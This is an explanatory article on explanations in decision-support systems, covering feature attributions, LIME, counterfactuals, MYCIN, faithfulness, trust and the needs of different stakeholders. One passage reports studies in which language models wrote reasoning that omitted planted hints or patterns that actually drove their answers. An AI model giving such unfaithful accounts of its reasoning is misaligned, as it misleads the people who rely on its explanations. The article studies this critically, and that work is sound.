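# Explanations in decision-support systems: what they are for and how to evaluate them

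## What is an explanation in a decision-support system?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a prediction, an alert or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use these systems to help diagnose patients, banks to help decide who gets a loan, and some judges to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. An explanation is information that comes with the output and shows why the system produced it, or how the system works in general.

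Whether a piece of information explains something depends on who is asking. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give the example of asking why a car is red. In a physics lesson, the answer is about wavelengths of light. For a police officer who was looking for a blue car, the answer is that someone painted it. On their account, a reason becomes an explanation when it bears on the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. The explanation need only be roughly true. A bank clerk who tells an applicant that the algorithm returned a "no" has given her a reason for the refusal but not an explanation.

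### One decision from start to finish

Suppose a patient sees a doctor with sneezing and a headache, but no fatigue. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a paper on explaining the output of any model, uses this example. Someone enters the symptoms, and a model turns them into a score, here a probability of flu. The model is a mathematical function that its developers fitted to the records of earlier patients. An interface displays the score with an explanation next to it. The doctor considers both along with what else she knows about the patient, then decides.

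A laboratory test may later show whether the patient had flu, but if nobody orders one and the patient recovers, the answer stays unknown. In lending, such gaps are routine, because a bank that rejects an applicant never observes whether she would have repaid. Anyone counting correct decisions has to account for these gaps, since the count covers only cases where the answer became known.

### What the person sees

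In the flu case, the doctor sees a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Sneezing and headache appear in green as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue appears in red as evidence against it. For an image, a feature attribution is shown as a heatmap, which colours the regions that raised or lowered the score.

Another interface might show the doctor similar past cases and leave the comparison to her. For example, it might show the three earlier patients whose symptoms were closest to the current patient's, with the diagnosis each eventually received.

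A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells him it would have approved the loan if he earned £45,000. Formally, the score was p when the variables V had values v, and would have been p′ if V had had values v′ and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, v′ is as close to v as possible. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the closest change is not always the most helpful, because people cannot change some variables, and they suggest offering several counterfactuals. Producing a counterfactual explanation doesn't require describing the model's internal workings. The explanation also describes only the model, so it doesn't show how a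 higher income would affect the applicant's ability to repay.

Rules and points scores show the user the reasoning itself. A points score for flu might give two points for a temperature above 38°C, one for a cough and one for contact with a known case, and recommend a test at three points. Rules go back to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints one of its rules in full. Under this rule, an organism that is gram-negative and round is *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8. When MYCIN requested information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, including which conditions were already met and which were still open. Typing WHY again moved one goal up the chain of reasoning. Typing HOW moved down the chain, to the rules or the doctor's earlier answers behind a given conclusion.

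Finally, a language model can produce an explanation in prose. It may write a justification after its answer or write out intermediate steps first, which researchers call a chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. When asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, the model writes what looks like a student's working, in which Pythagoras' theorem gives 13 cm for the third side and the three sides add up to 30 cm.

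### Where these explanations came from

MYCIN's first explanation facility was a debugging command that displayed the current rule in program code. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team's own history, the team realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, and by 1973 it had one. A later survey of 200 physicians found that good explanations were the most important requirement for a consultation system. The team also realised that its explanations were limited because MYCIN had no record of why a rule was true or what the user had already asked. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) recounts that a successor, NEOMYCIN, added explanations of diagnostic strategy. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers continued the work in the 1980s with tutoring programs and systems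 that reasoned from past cases. Recommender systems followed, which had to explain why a customer should want a particular film. Machine learning then replaced hand-written rules with functions learned from data, which few people could interpret. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) reports that the US defence research agency DARPA began a programme on explainable AI in 2016, and that American credit laws oblige lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Language models later made explanations in fluent English easy to produce.

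### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

A points score is an interpretable model because a person can work through it by hand from the inputs to the output, so the model serves as its own explanation. Nobody can work through a neural network with millions of parameters this way. Developers who want to explain its output add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has run.

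The method of Ribeiro and colleagues, LIME, shows what this involves. To explain one flu prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record by removing symptoms at random, and runs the model on each copy. It gives most weight to the copies that are closest to the real record. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and the weights in that sum are the numbers the doctor sees. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

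L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the model that needs explaining, π measures how close each copy is to the real record, L adds up the squared differences between f and g with π as the weights, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. In practice the penalty is a cap on how many inputs the explanation may contain. So the method trades accuracy about the model against brevity for the reader, and a user who sees six tidy bars is looking at the outcome of that trade. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model behaves very irregularly even in the neighbourhood of this one patient, there may be no faithful explanation of this form to find.

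LIME explains one output, while other explanations cover the whole model. The two can disagree without either being wrong, since an input that matters a great deal across all patients may have made no difference to this one. Several explanations of single outputs can still reveal a general fault when examined together. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on posts it had not seen in training. LIME then showed that some of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, a problem the accuracy figure did not reveal. A developer can look at many outputs and retrain the model, but a doctor with one patient in front of her has much less evidence to judge by.

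An interpretable model still needs checking. Cynthia Rudin has argued that such models give more faithful explanations by design, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has verified it. Their example is attention, the set of weights that a language network computes over the words of its input. Many researchers read these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that reading. Interpretability also depends on size, since a weighted sum of three inputs is easy to follow but one of three thousand is not, although the mathematics is the same.

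### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Plausibility is the degree to which it seems right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted punctuation unconvincing, reject those outputs, and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs.

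That explanation works well for a user who only needs to catch errors, at least for as long as the pattern holds. Jacovi and Goldberg's other example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge acts on grounds that played no part in the prediction. Any explanation shorter than the model loses something, so they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and on which tasks, instead of sorting methods into faithful and unfaithful.

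The distinction is especially important for language models because their explanations are so plausible. In one set of experiments reviewed by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models often chose that position on new questions too, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern. In another, Chen and colleagues planted an answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

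These models are now old, and planted hints are an artificial test that, as Barez and colleagues note, can overstate the problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought, were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though the comparison covered only one type of hint. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to unfaithful reasoning without any planted hint, as when a model answers "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. It is hard to say how unfaithful current models are, partly because researchers measure faithfulness with several indirect tests, and the results vary with the task and the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this an open validation problem.

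Many developers build on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and about 22% treated the written reasoning as a true account of how the model computed its answer. Of the 35 medical papers, 14 did so, which is worrying even though the sample is small.

### How people explain things to each other

Most designers of explanations have relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) instead surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other.

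People ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil, which people often leave unstated. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but useless when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because heat would explain that equally well. Knowing the foil also makes explaining easier. An explanation of why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" can mention just the eight legs and leave out the eyes and wings. A standard feature attribution for a flu diagnosis is the same whether the doctor was expecting a cold, an allergy or nothing at all.

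People also explain things by picking one or two of many causes, and extra detail does harm. In experiments by Tetlock and Boettger, participants predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Irrelevant facts about him made both predictions less extreme, apparently because participants assumed that anything they were told must matter. The effect disappeared when the experimenters explained that they had picked the facts at random. An attribution chart with twenty bars may well dilute the two that matter in the same way. Miller also finds that citing causes satisfies people more than citing probabilities, and that explanation is a kind of conversation, in which the speaker allows for what the listener already believes and the listener can ask further questions.

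Nearly all of this evidence concerns people talking to people. Miller argues that it carries over to software, but this has not been established. Some philosophers also deny that every "why" has a foil, since people sometimes ask out of curiosity. But the review identifies a conflict of interest that applies directly to decision support. The person explaining may want to be believed, while the person listening wants to understand, and a convincing explanation can win belief at the expense of understanding.

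### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Trust is a person's attitude that the system will help them under uncertainty, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. Reliance is how closely a person's decisions follow the system's advice, and researchers measure it by observing what people do. Trust and reliance don't always match. A nurse may think poorly of an alert system but follow it because overriding an alert means filling in a form, while a consultant may praise the system in a survey but never change a decision because of it.

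Neither high trust nor high reliance is good in itself. Ribeiro and colleagues mention earlier findings that explanations made people more willing to accept film recommendations, but accepting a bad film raises the acceptance rate as much as accepting a good one. They also treat it as clear that a doctor decides better with an intelligible explanation. Their flu example illustrates this claim about doctors' decisions but does not test it.

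Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without weighing the evidence against it. Suppose the patient with the headache also has a stiff neck, which can be a sign of meningitis, and the system has no field for it. A doctor who sees "flu" on the screen and stops examining the patient shows automation bias. A doctor who notices the stiff neck, considers it and still wrongly settles on flu has also relied on bad advice, but for a different reason, and she might need a different remedy. An explanation could reduce automation bias or make it worse. A list of three symptoms might prompt the doctor to notice that the stiff neck is missing, while a fluent paragraph in favour of flu might persuade her that there is nothing left to check.

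## What are explanations for?

Tintarev and Masthoff's *Explaining Recommendations* lists seven benefits that an explanation may bring: transparency, scrutability, trust, effectiveness, persuasiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. The list comes from research on recommender systems, the software that suggests films, products or news, and many later authors build on it. It also applies to alerts. Suppose hospital software warns a doctor that a patient on her ward probably has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and recommends antibiotics. Below the warning it lists the patient's high temperature, fast pulse and raised white cell count. The definitions in the table follow *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations in Decision Support* (Nunes and Jannach, 2020).

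| Aim | What the explanation should do | Success in the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | The doctor learns which readings raised the score |
| Scrutability | Let the user tell the system it is wrong | She reports a loose pulse sensor and the software recalculates |
| Trust | Increase the user's confidence in the system | She feels surer of the next alert |
| Effectiveness | Help the user make good decisions | She treats the patients who have sepsis and spares the others |
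| Persuasiveness | Convince the user to take up the advice | She orders the antibiotics |
| Efficiency | Help the user decide faster | She decides in one minute instead of five |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | She likes the alert screen |

An explanation that leads a clinician to order antibiotics for a patient who turns out not to have sepsis is persuasive but not effective. Tintarev and Masthoff's *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (2012) warns that these aims can be incompatible, so anyone who tests an explanation has to state which aim they are testing.

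Authors also define these terms differently. Reiter (2019), in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*, uses "scrutability" for helping users detect the system's mistakes, which matters most when the user knows something the system doesn't. For example, a doctor can examine the patient, while a program may have only the medical record. Under Reiter's definition, the doctor who notices the loose sensor already has what she needed from the explanation, but the definition in the table also requires a way for her to correct the reading.

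### From a flat list to a hierarchy

Nunes and Jannach object that such lists suggest the aims are independent, when some are means to others. A doctor may trust the alert more because she can see how it works, and the company that sells it may want her trust mainly so that the hospital keeps using the product.

The aims of explanations can be sorted into three levels. The top level contains stakeholder goals, which are for people to accept the advice, keep using the system, learn about the subject or make more correct decisions. The middle level contains the qualities that users perceive in the system, such as usefulness, ease of use and trustworthiness. The bottom level contains the purposes of the explanation itself, which are effectiveness, efficiency, persuasiveness and transparency. A designer starts at the top level and works down. For example, a provider that wants long-term customers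 might decide that customers need to feel confident in their decisions, and therefore design explanations that help them judge whether a recommendation suits them.

The hierarchy usefully separates transparency from perceived transparency, since a user may believe she has seen how a system works when she hasn't. Control can be misperceived too. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that placebo controls, which do nothing, may still make users more satisfied. Nunes and Jannach are less careful with scrutability, which they list as a perceived quality but define as the ability to receive and use feedback. A system either has that ability or lacks it, whatever users perceive.

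Nunes and Jannach built the hierarchy from a systematic review. In August 2016 they searched four databases, found 1,209 papers and kept the 217 that met criteria they had fixed in advance. Of these, 190 proposed a technique for generating explanations or described a tool that had one. Most didn't state a purpose outright, so they looked for sentences that implied one. They sorted these sentences using Tintarev and Masthoff's seven aims plus two, education and debugging, from an older list by Buchanan and Shortliffe. That list was drawn up for expert systems (Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes, 2019). Transparency was the most common purpose, followed by effectiveness. Twenty-one papers had no sentence about purpose.

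The review therefore shows what researchers hoped to achieve. Only 40 of the 190 papers evaluated their explanations with anything more than a toy example, and none of the user studies in the review tested scrutability or debugging. The review also excluded explanations made for data scientists, who do much of the debugging. Where the two older lists had different words for similar purposes, Nunes and Jannach kept the newer word, so "acceptance" became "trust". This merger is questionable because a doctor can accept an alert she distrusts.

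### How an explanation is supposed to work

The hierarchy says little about how reading an explanation helps anyone reach a goal. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, propose a model of this process:

explanation method → information → understanding → interest satisfied or not

The process starts when someone has an interest in the system that it doesn't yet satisfy. Say the ward doctor wants to know when she can safely ignore the sepsis alert. The designers choose an explanation method to suit that interest, and the method produces information, here the list of three readings. Working through the list changes her understanding, because she now sees that the alert responds to a fast pulse whatever its cause. If this doesn't satisfy her interest, the designers try a different explanation.

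Context affects the last two steps. A doctor in a hurry may understand less from the same list, and when a life is at stake she may have to understand more before she is satisfied.

Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways of satisfying an interest. Someone who cares about fairness wants the system to be fair (the substantial side) and wants to be able to tell whether it is (the epistemic side). An explanation can always help with the epistemic side, but it often does nothing for the substantial side. A regulator may learn from an explanation that a system discriminates, but someone still has to fix the system. For other interests, the two sides nearly coincide. A doctor who understands an alert better, for example, can already decide more independently of it.

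The model helps locate a failure. If doctors ignore good alerts as often after the hospital adds explanations as before, they may not have understood the list, or they may have understood it but it didn't address their reasons for ignoring alerts. These problems need different remedies, and counting ignored alerts doesn't show which one the hospital has.

Its weakest point is the claim that understanding is crucial for satisfying interests in general. The highlighted punctuation in Jacovi and Goldberg's example helps users without teaching them anything about how the model works. Persuasion doesn't require understanding either. The evidence for the claim is also thin. Langer and colleagues collected 29 interests from more than 100 publications, most of which only claimed that explanations would help satisfy them.

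### Purposes beyond the recommender lists

A bad film recommendation mostly affects the person who watches the film. Decision-support systems also affect people other than the user, such as patients, applicants and defendants, who may never see the system's output. Explanations in these systems therefore have purposes that the seven aims don't cover.

Debugging is the oldest purpose of explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) lists four reasons to explain a model: to justify its decisions, to control it, to improve it and to discover something from it. Debugging is part of control. An explanation meant for debugging can be useless to anyone else. Reiter and his colleagues showed a professor of ecology some explanations from a program that classified leaves, and he struggled with some that mentioned features he didn't normally use, though the engineer who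 built the program would have understood them.

Discovery means learning about the world from what a model has learned. If an explanation showed that a sepsis model gave great weight to a blood value that nobody had linked to infection, researchers would have a hypothesis to test. As Vilone and Longo point out, models find associations that may not be causal, so the explanation alone would not establish a causal link.

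Accountability is the ability to identify who is to blame for a mistake. Boge's *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* discusses a case from Baum and colleagues in which a hiring system ranks an applicant called April last. The ranking depends heavily on her being a Black woman, but nobody at the company knows this. Baum and colleagues argue that an employee with a suitable explanation could bear direct responsibility for rejecting her. The explanation would help April and the regulator, and the employee could no longer say he didn't know why the system ranked her last.

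Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it on its grounds. Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactual explanations would make this possible, but a counterfactual can leave out the information the person needs. In *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Buchholz (2022) imagines Anne, who thinks a bank refused her a loan because her salary is too low, when in fact her application contained transposed digits. If the bank tells her that a higher income would have changed the result, that may be true of the model, but it will confirm her mistake. A list of the figures the system used would help her more, because she could spot the wrong one.

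The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approached the matter differently in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), also known as NIST IR 8312. Its principles are requirements that apply whatever the purpose:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand them.
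- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

Explanation accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, rules out persuasive falsehoods even when they would serve the provider's goals. It can conflict with the requirement that explanations be meaningful. Reiter describes a model that gives John, a 67-year-old smoker, a 6% chance of developing lung cancer within six years. The most accurate explanation lists every input along with the result. Reiter thinks people would more easily follow the statement that John may develop cancer because he has smoked a pack a day for fifty years, even though cancer doesn't run in his family. The model itself doesn't sort facts into good and bad ones this way.

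None of the seven aims corresponds to knowledge limits. These limits matter in another of Reiter's examples, where someone applies a cancer model trained only on Americans to a person who grew up malnourished in Delhi.

### Conflicts between purposes

An explanation that persuades people to follow wrong advice leads them to a bad decision. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, says that persuasiveness mainly benefits providers, such as online sellers, and doesn't depend on whether the explanation accurately describes the model.

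Researchers can measure how much an explanation oversells an item. In *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023), the same users rated an item from its explanation and from its full description. A difference near zero indicates effectiveness, because both led to the same judgement. A higher rating from the explanation indicates persuasion. The difference averaged 0.2 in one domain and −0.3 in the other. These overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out, so the overall average of −0.1 makes the explanations look more effective than they were.

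The same method could work for the sepsis alert. After the doctor reads the explanation, a researcher would ask her how likely sepsis is, and ask again after she reads the whole record. If her estimate falls from 70% to 40%, the explanation probably made the alert too convincing. A laboratory result would be a better standard, since the record can also mislead her.

Transparency conflicts with trust when the system is poor. Langer and colleagues reason that people who understand little about a system trust it too much because they don't know when it fails, and that a better explanation may lower their trust by revealing this. They cite an experiment on automated personnel selection in which extra information made the system seem more transparent but reduced acceptance.

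In a robotics study in Nunes and Jannach's review, by contrast, explanations that gave the robot's confidence and sensor data raised trust when the robot's ability was low and made no difference when it was high. Perhaps people trusted the weak robot more because they could tell its good advice from its bad, but this is a guess. The study suggests that the conflict isn't inevitable, and that it may depend on whether an explanation only reveals that a system makes errors or also helps people catch them.

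Explanations can help people make better decisions, but they can also slow them down. In the few user studies in Nunes and Jannach's review that measured efficiency, people mostly took longer with explanations because they had more to read. In another study in the review, Gregor found that people solved problems better when they consulted explanations more often, particularly when the task required them to work with the system. Nunes and Jannach therefore suggest that more effective explanations may also take longer to use. On a ward, this delay can do harm, because a patient with sepsis gets worse while the doctor reads. A hospital can measure both effects, but it still has to decide how much delay a better decision is worth, and the right answer may differ between an emergency department and an outpatient clinic.

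### Is trust a proper goal?

There is a reasonable case for using explanations to raise trust. Reiter points out that doctors and engineers are legally and morally liable for the advice they accept, so they won't use a system they don't trust, however good it is. Boge describes a conference where the organisers asked attendees to imagine that they needed cancer surgery and could choose between a human surgeon, with a 15% risk of death, and a robot that nobody could explain, with a 2% risk. All but one chose the human. If a hundred real patients chose the same way, about 13 more would die than if they all chose the robot, so an explanation that made them comfortable with the robot would save lives.

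The example depends on its stipulated death rates. If they were reversed, an explanation that only made people comfortable would lead to more deaths, yet it would be just as successful when measured by trust. Trust was desirable in the original case because the robot was reliable, which surgeons would learn from trials. The proper goal is therefore warranted trust, meaning trust that the system deserves in the situation at hand. Langer and colleagues similarly define the interest as calibrating appropriate trust, because too little trust leads people to interfere with a system that works, and too much leads them to follow it when they should object.

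To test whether explanations lead to warranted trust, a researcher has to vary the quality of the system, or of its individual outputs, and check whether trust rises for the good ones and falls for the bad ones. A questionnaire that finds higher trust after an explanation can't show whether that trust is warranted.

Explanations may not be the best way to justify confidence in a model. Durán and Formanek, whom Boge cites, argue that extensive testing can do this without any insight into the model's workings. That seems right for a hospital choosing which system to buy. Testing helps less with a single alert, because even a thoroughly tested model is sometimes wrong, and a doctor can't tell from its average accuracy whether this alert is a mistake.

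### Fixing the purpose first

Buchholz turns these observations into a general rule. He starts from means-end epistemology, the view that people ought to adopt a means if and only if it furthers their end. He applies this view to explanation methods and concludes that a method should produce an explanation of topic t, for person s, to achieve goal g. All three must be specified before anyone can judge whether a method is suitable. Specifying only the person is not enough, because a loan applicant interested in machine learning might ask both why the bank refused her and how the system works, and these questions need different answers.

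Goals can form a chain, and Buchholz recommends working backwards from the final goal. Suppose the hospital wants fewer unnecessary courses of antibiotics. Doctors must then recognise false alarms, which requires knowing what the software can't take into account, for example that a patient has just climbed the stairs. So the explanation should identify what is missing from the data. The list of readings that raised the score doesn't provide this information, although it looked like a sensible explanation at the start.

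Buchholz complains that high-level regulation neglects this step. He notes that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act, still a draft when he wrote, specifies exactly what its transparency requirements are for. If that purpose is left unspecified, a company could comply by publishing something that helps nobody.

The rule is limited because it takes the goal as given. If a seller's goal is to close sales, the best explanation under the rule is whichever one closes them, even if it is misleading. Reasons for rejecting that goal have to come from outside the rule, and Langer and colleagues look to ethics and law for them. They accept that some of the interests people have in a system will turn out to be unjustifiable.

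Boge thinks explaining some aspect of a model to somebody is only ever a proximate aim. The ultimate aim depends on the setting. In medicine it may be to save lives, and in law to establish who is responsible. This is a fair objection to the formula Boge quotes, which mentions only topic and person. Buchholz's longer version can include the ultimate aim in g.

Boge holds that in science, however, the ultimate aim is understanding itself. Many philosophers consider understanding the highest good that inquiry can deliver, and value knowledge because it leads to understanding. Even very accurate predictions would not satisfy a scientist on their own. Boge describes work in physics in which researchers compare a learned model's decisions with variables that physicists already understand, hoping to replace the model with one that explains the phenomenon. So far they have done this on well-understood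 benchmark data, and it may be much harder on new data.

Something similar holds outside science. April might want to know why the company rejected her even if she had no intention of complaining or applying again, and it would be odd to call an honest answer worthless because she did nothing with it. Understanding also has practical value, because an explanation designed for one decision may be useless for the next, whereas someone who understands a system can answer questions that its designers never anticipated. Langer and colleagues make the related point that growing understanding satisfies the epistemic side of more and more interests.

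Even someone who values understanding for its own sake has to say what the person should understand. The scientists Boge describes want to understand the phenomenon, and they care about the model only as a means to that. A doctor could learn exactly how the sepsis alert computes its score without learning anything about sepsis.

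## Who needs an explanation, and what do they need to know?

The person in Buchholz's formula is hard to specify because a decision-support system affects many people besides its user. Suppose a welfare agency uses a tool to score every benefit claim for fraud. Claims that score above 70 out of 100 go to a caseworker, who decides whether to open an investigation. One woman's claim scores 82. A feature attribution next to the score shows that a bank account she shares with another claimant raised it most, followed by her three addresses in one year. In fact, she had left her husband, stayed with her sister and used her sister's account, and then found a flat.

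The developer, the caseworker, the manager, an auditor and the woman herself could all ask for an explanation of this score. Researchers have sorted people like these by role, by what they know and want, and by the questions they ask.

### Sorting people by role

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) defines six roles by a person's relation to the system. Creators own or build it, operators enter data and receive the output, and executors make the decision. Decision-subjects are the people the decision affects, and data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model. Examiners audit or investigate the system.

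Distinguishing operators from executors can show who makes the decision. In one scenario from Tomsett and colleagues, a lender's front-desk staff run the software and tell the applicant the result, but senior staff are the executors because they wrote the rule that turns a score into an offer. By the same reasoning, if the caseworker opens an investigation into every claim that scores above 70, the manager who chose that threshold has made the decision for her. If she weighs each claim, she is an executor too. Tomsett and colleagues found the distinction hard to apply themselves, and debated whether the executor in a medical case is the doctor or the patient.

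Grouping people by role includes some who never see the system's output. For example, earlier claimants whose records trained the fraud model are data-subjects. An explanation of somebody else's score doesn't help them, but they may want to know what would happen if they had their records deleted. A neural network would stay the same until someone retrained it, while a method that compares each new claim with stored ones would change immediately.

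People in different roles can also have conflicting interests. Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may not want applicants to understand its system too well, in case they learn to game it. A welfare agency has the same worry.

### Sorting people by what they know and want

A person's role is a poor guide to what they can understand. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, point out that a doctor and a patient may both count as "consumers" of a medical model although they need different explanations. Roles also link each need too closely to one group of people. Researchers usually treat debugging as the developer's job, but it can depend on something only the claimant knows, such as why she used her sister's account.

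Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge can be formal (learned by study), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned by living). Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the social setting, which they call the milieu. A caseworker might have formal knowledge of benefit law and personal knowledge of how families share money when rent is due, but know nothing about machine learning.

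Needs come at three levels. The long-term goals are to understand the model and to trust it. Below them are seven objectives:

- debug or improve the model
- make sure it complies with rules
- decide what to do with its output
- justify an action to someone else
- find out how one's data is used
- learn about the subject
- contest a decision

The lowest level consists of tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable, and a single task can serve several objectives. For example, knowing that the fraud score is unreliable for people who have just moved would help the caseworker decide whether to investigate and help the claimant object.

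Suresh and colleagues tested their scheme by using it to sort 58 papers on interpretability. Debugging and justifying an action came up in 21 papers each, contesting a decision in 7, and learning how one's data is used in 6. The papers on contesting and data use mostly gave legal arguments for these needs and offered few methods of meeting them. The counts are rough, since the sample wasn't random and the coders had designed the scheme, but the gap between the first two needs and the last two is large.

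The scheme also helps researchers choose participants. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students could stand in for doctors in some experiments because they have the same formal knowledge. However, a study of loan explanations may be misleading if its participants don't share the applicants' life experience. Researchers would have the same problem if they tested benefit-fraud explanations on students who had never claimed a benefit.

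Suresh and colleagues found persuasion in some of the papers but left it out of the scheme because it is a need that a company imposes on people rather than one they have themselves. That is reasonable for a list of people's needs, but a designer who uses only this list may overlook the agency's interests, which a list of roles would have included.

### Sorting people by the question they ask

One person can need different explanations on different days. A caseworker in her first week may want to know what data the tool uses, and a month later she may only want to know why it flagged this claim. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a bank of questions that users might ask. It has nine categories:

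| Category | Example for the fraud tool |
|---|---|
| Input | What claims did the model learn from? |
| Output | What does a score of 82 mean, and what should I do with it? |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? |
| How | How does it score claims in general? |
| Why | Why did this claim score 82? |
| Why not | Why didn't it score below 70? |
| What if | What would the score be with two addresses? |
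| How to be that | What would have to change for it to fall below 70? |
| How to still be this | What could change without taking it below 70? |

Each category of question corresponds to techniques that can answer it, so a designer who knows the question can look up candidate methods. For example, a feature attribution answers "why", and a counterfactual explanation answers "how to be that". *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) later extended this idea to the whole design process, including evaluation, and demonstrated it on a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare.

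For the 2020 study, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM for 45 to 60 minutes each and showed them the questions on cards. The designers mentioned 170 user questions, of which 124 fitted the bank. The rest included questions about how the system changes over time and what its terms mean. Designers often ranked "why" first, and said that users mostly ask it after a surprise, when the foil is the result the users expected. One designer complained that LIME doesn't address this foil, because it would attribute poor predicted sales to a boot cut without showing whether a skinny cut would sell better.

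*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists ten questions that prompt people to look for an explanation, and matches each to a goal. Some of the questions are about working with the system, such as how much effort it will take and what to do when it gets something wrong. The goals are less useful than the questions because several are feelings, such as satisfaction at having understood the system, which a user can have without understanding it.

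Questions show what an explanation should contain, but not who is asking. The caseworker and the claimant may both ask why the claim scored 82, but they need the answer worded differently. Questions also don't reveal the needs of people who don't know enough to ask, such as data subjects who have never heard of the tool.

### Five people and one fraud score

All three ways of sorting are useful for the fraud tool. Roles identify the five people, questions identify what they want to find out, and each person's knowledge determines how to word the answer.

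| Person | Main question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the model go wrong, and why? | Errors and attributions across thousands of claims |
| Caseworker | What should I check in this claim? | The main reasons in the terms of benefit law, and what the tool doesn't know |
| Manager | Is 70 the right threshold? | The number of false alarms and missed frauds at each threshold |
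| Auditor | Does the tool follow the rules and treat groups fairly? | Results by group, and records of past scores and explanations |
| Claimant | What did the agency hold against me, and is it true? | The facts it used, in plain words, and a way to correct them |

The feature attribution on the screen suits the caseworker best. It gives her the shared account as a lead, and the reason behind a score often determines what to do next. A designer in Liao's study described supply-chain managers who need to know why the system predicts a late delivery, because they can't change the weather but may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. But the caseworker also needs to know that the tool has no information about separations.

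The developer can't learn much from one claim. Suppose earlier investigators checked shared accounts most closely and so found most of their fraud there. The model would then give shared accounts too much weight, and the developer would discover this only by comparing many claims and asking how the agency chose which ones to investigate. The manager doesn't need an explanation of this score, because she is deciding about every claim near the threshold.

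The auditor may arrive a year after the decision. Tomsett and colleagues argue that she should see the explanation the system gave at the time, and that if she changes the inputs, the system should respond as it would have then. The agency therefore has to store old explanations or old versions of the model, which is expensive if the model changes constantly.

From a counterfactual explanation, the claimant would learn that she would have scored below 70 with an account of her own. This implies that she should have avoided an innocent arrangement, and a real fraudster could learn from it what to change. Like Buchholz's loan applicant, she would do better with a list of the facts the agency used. Her legal entitlement is a separate matter.

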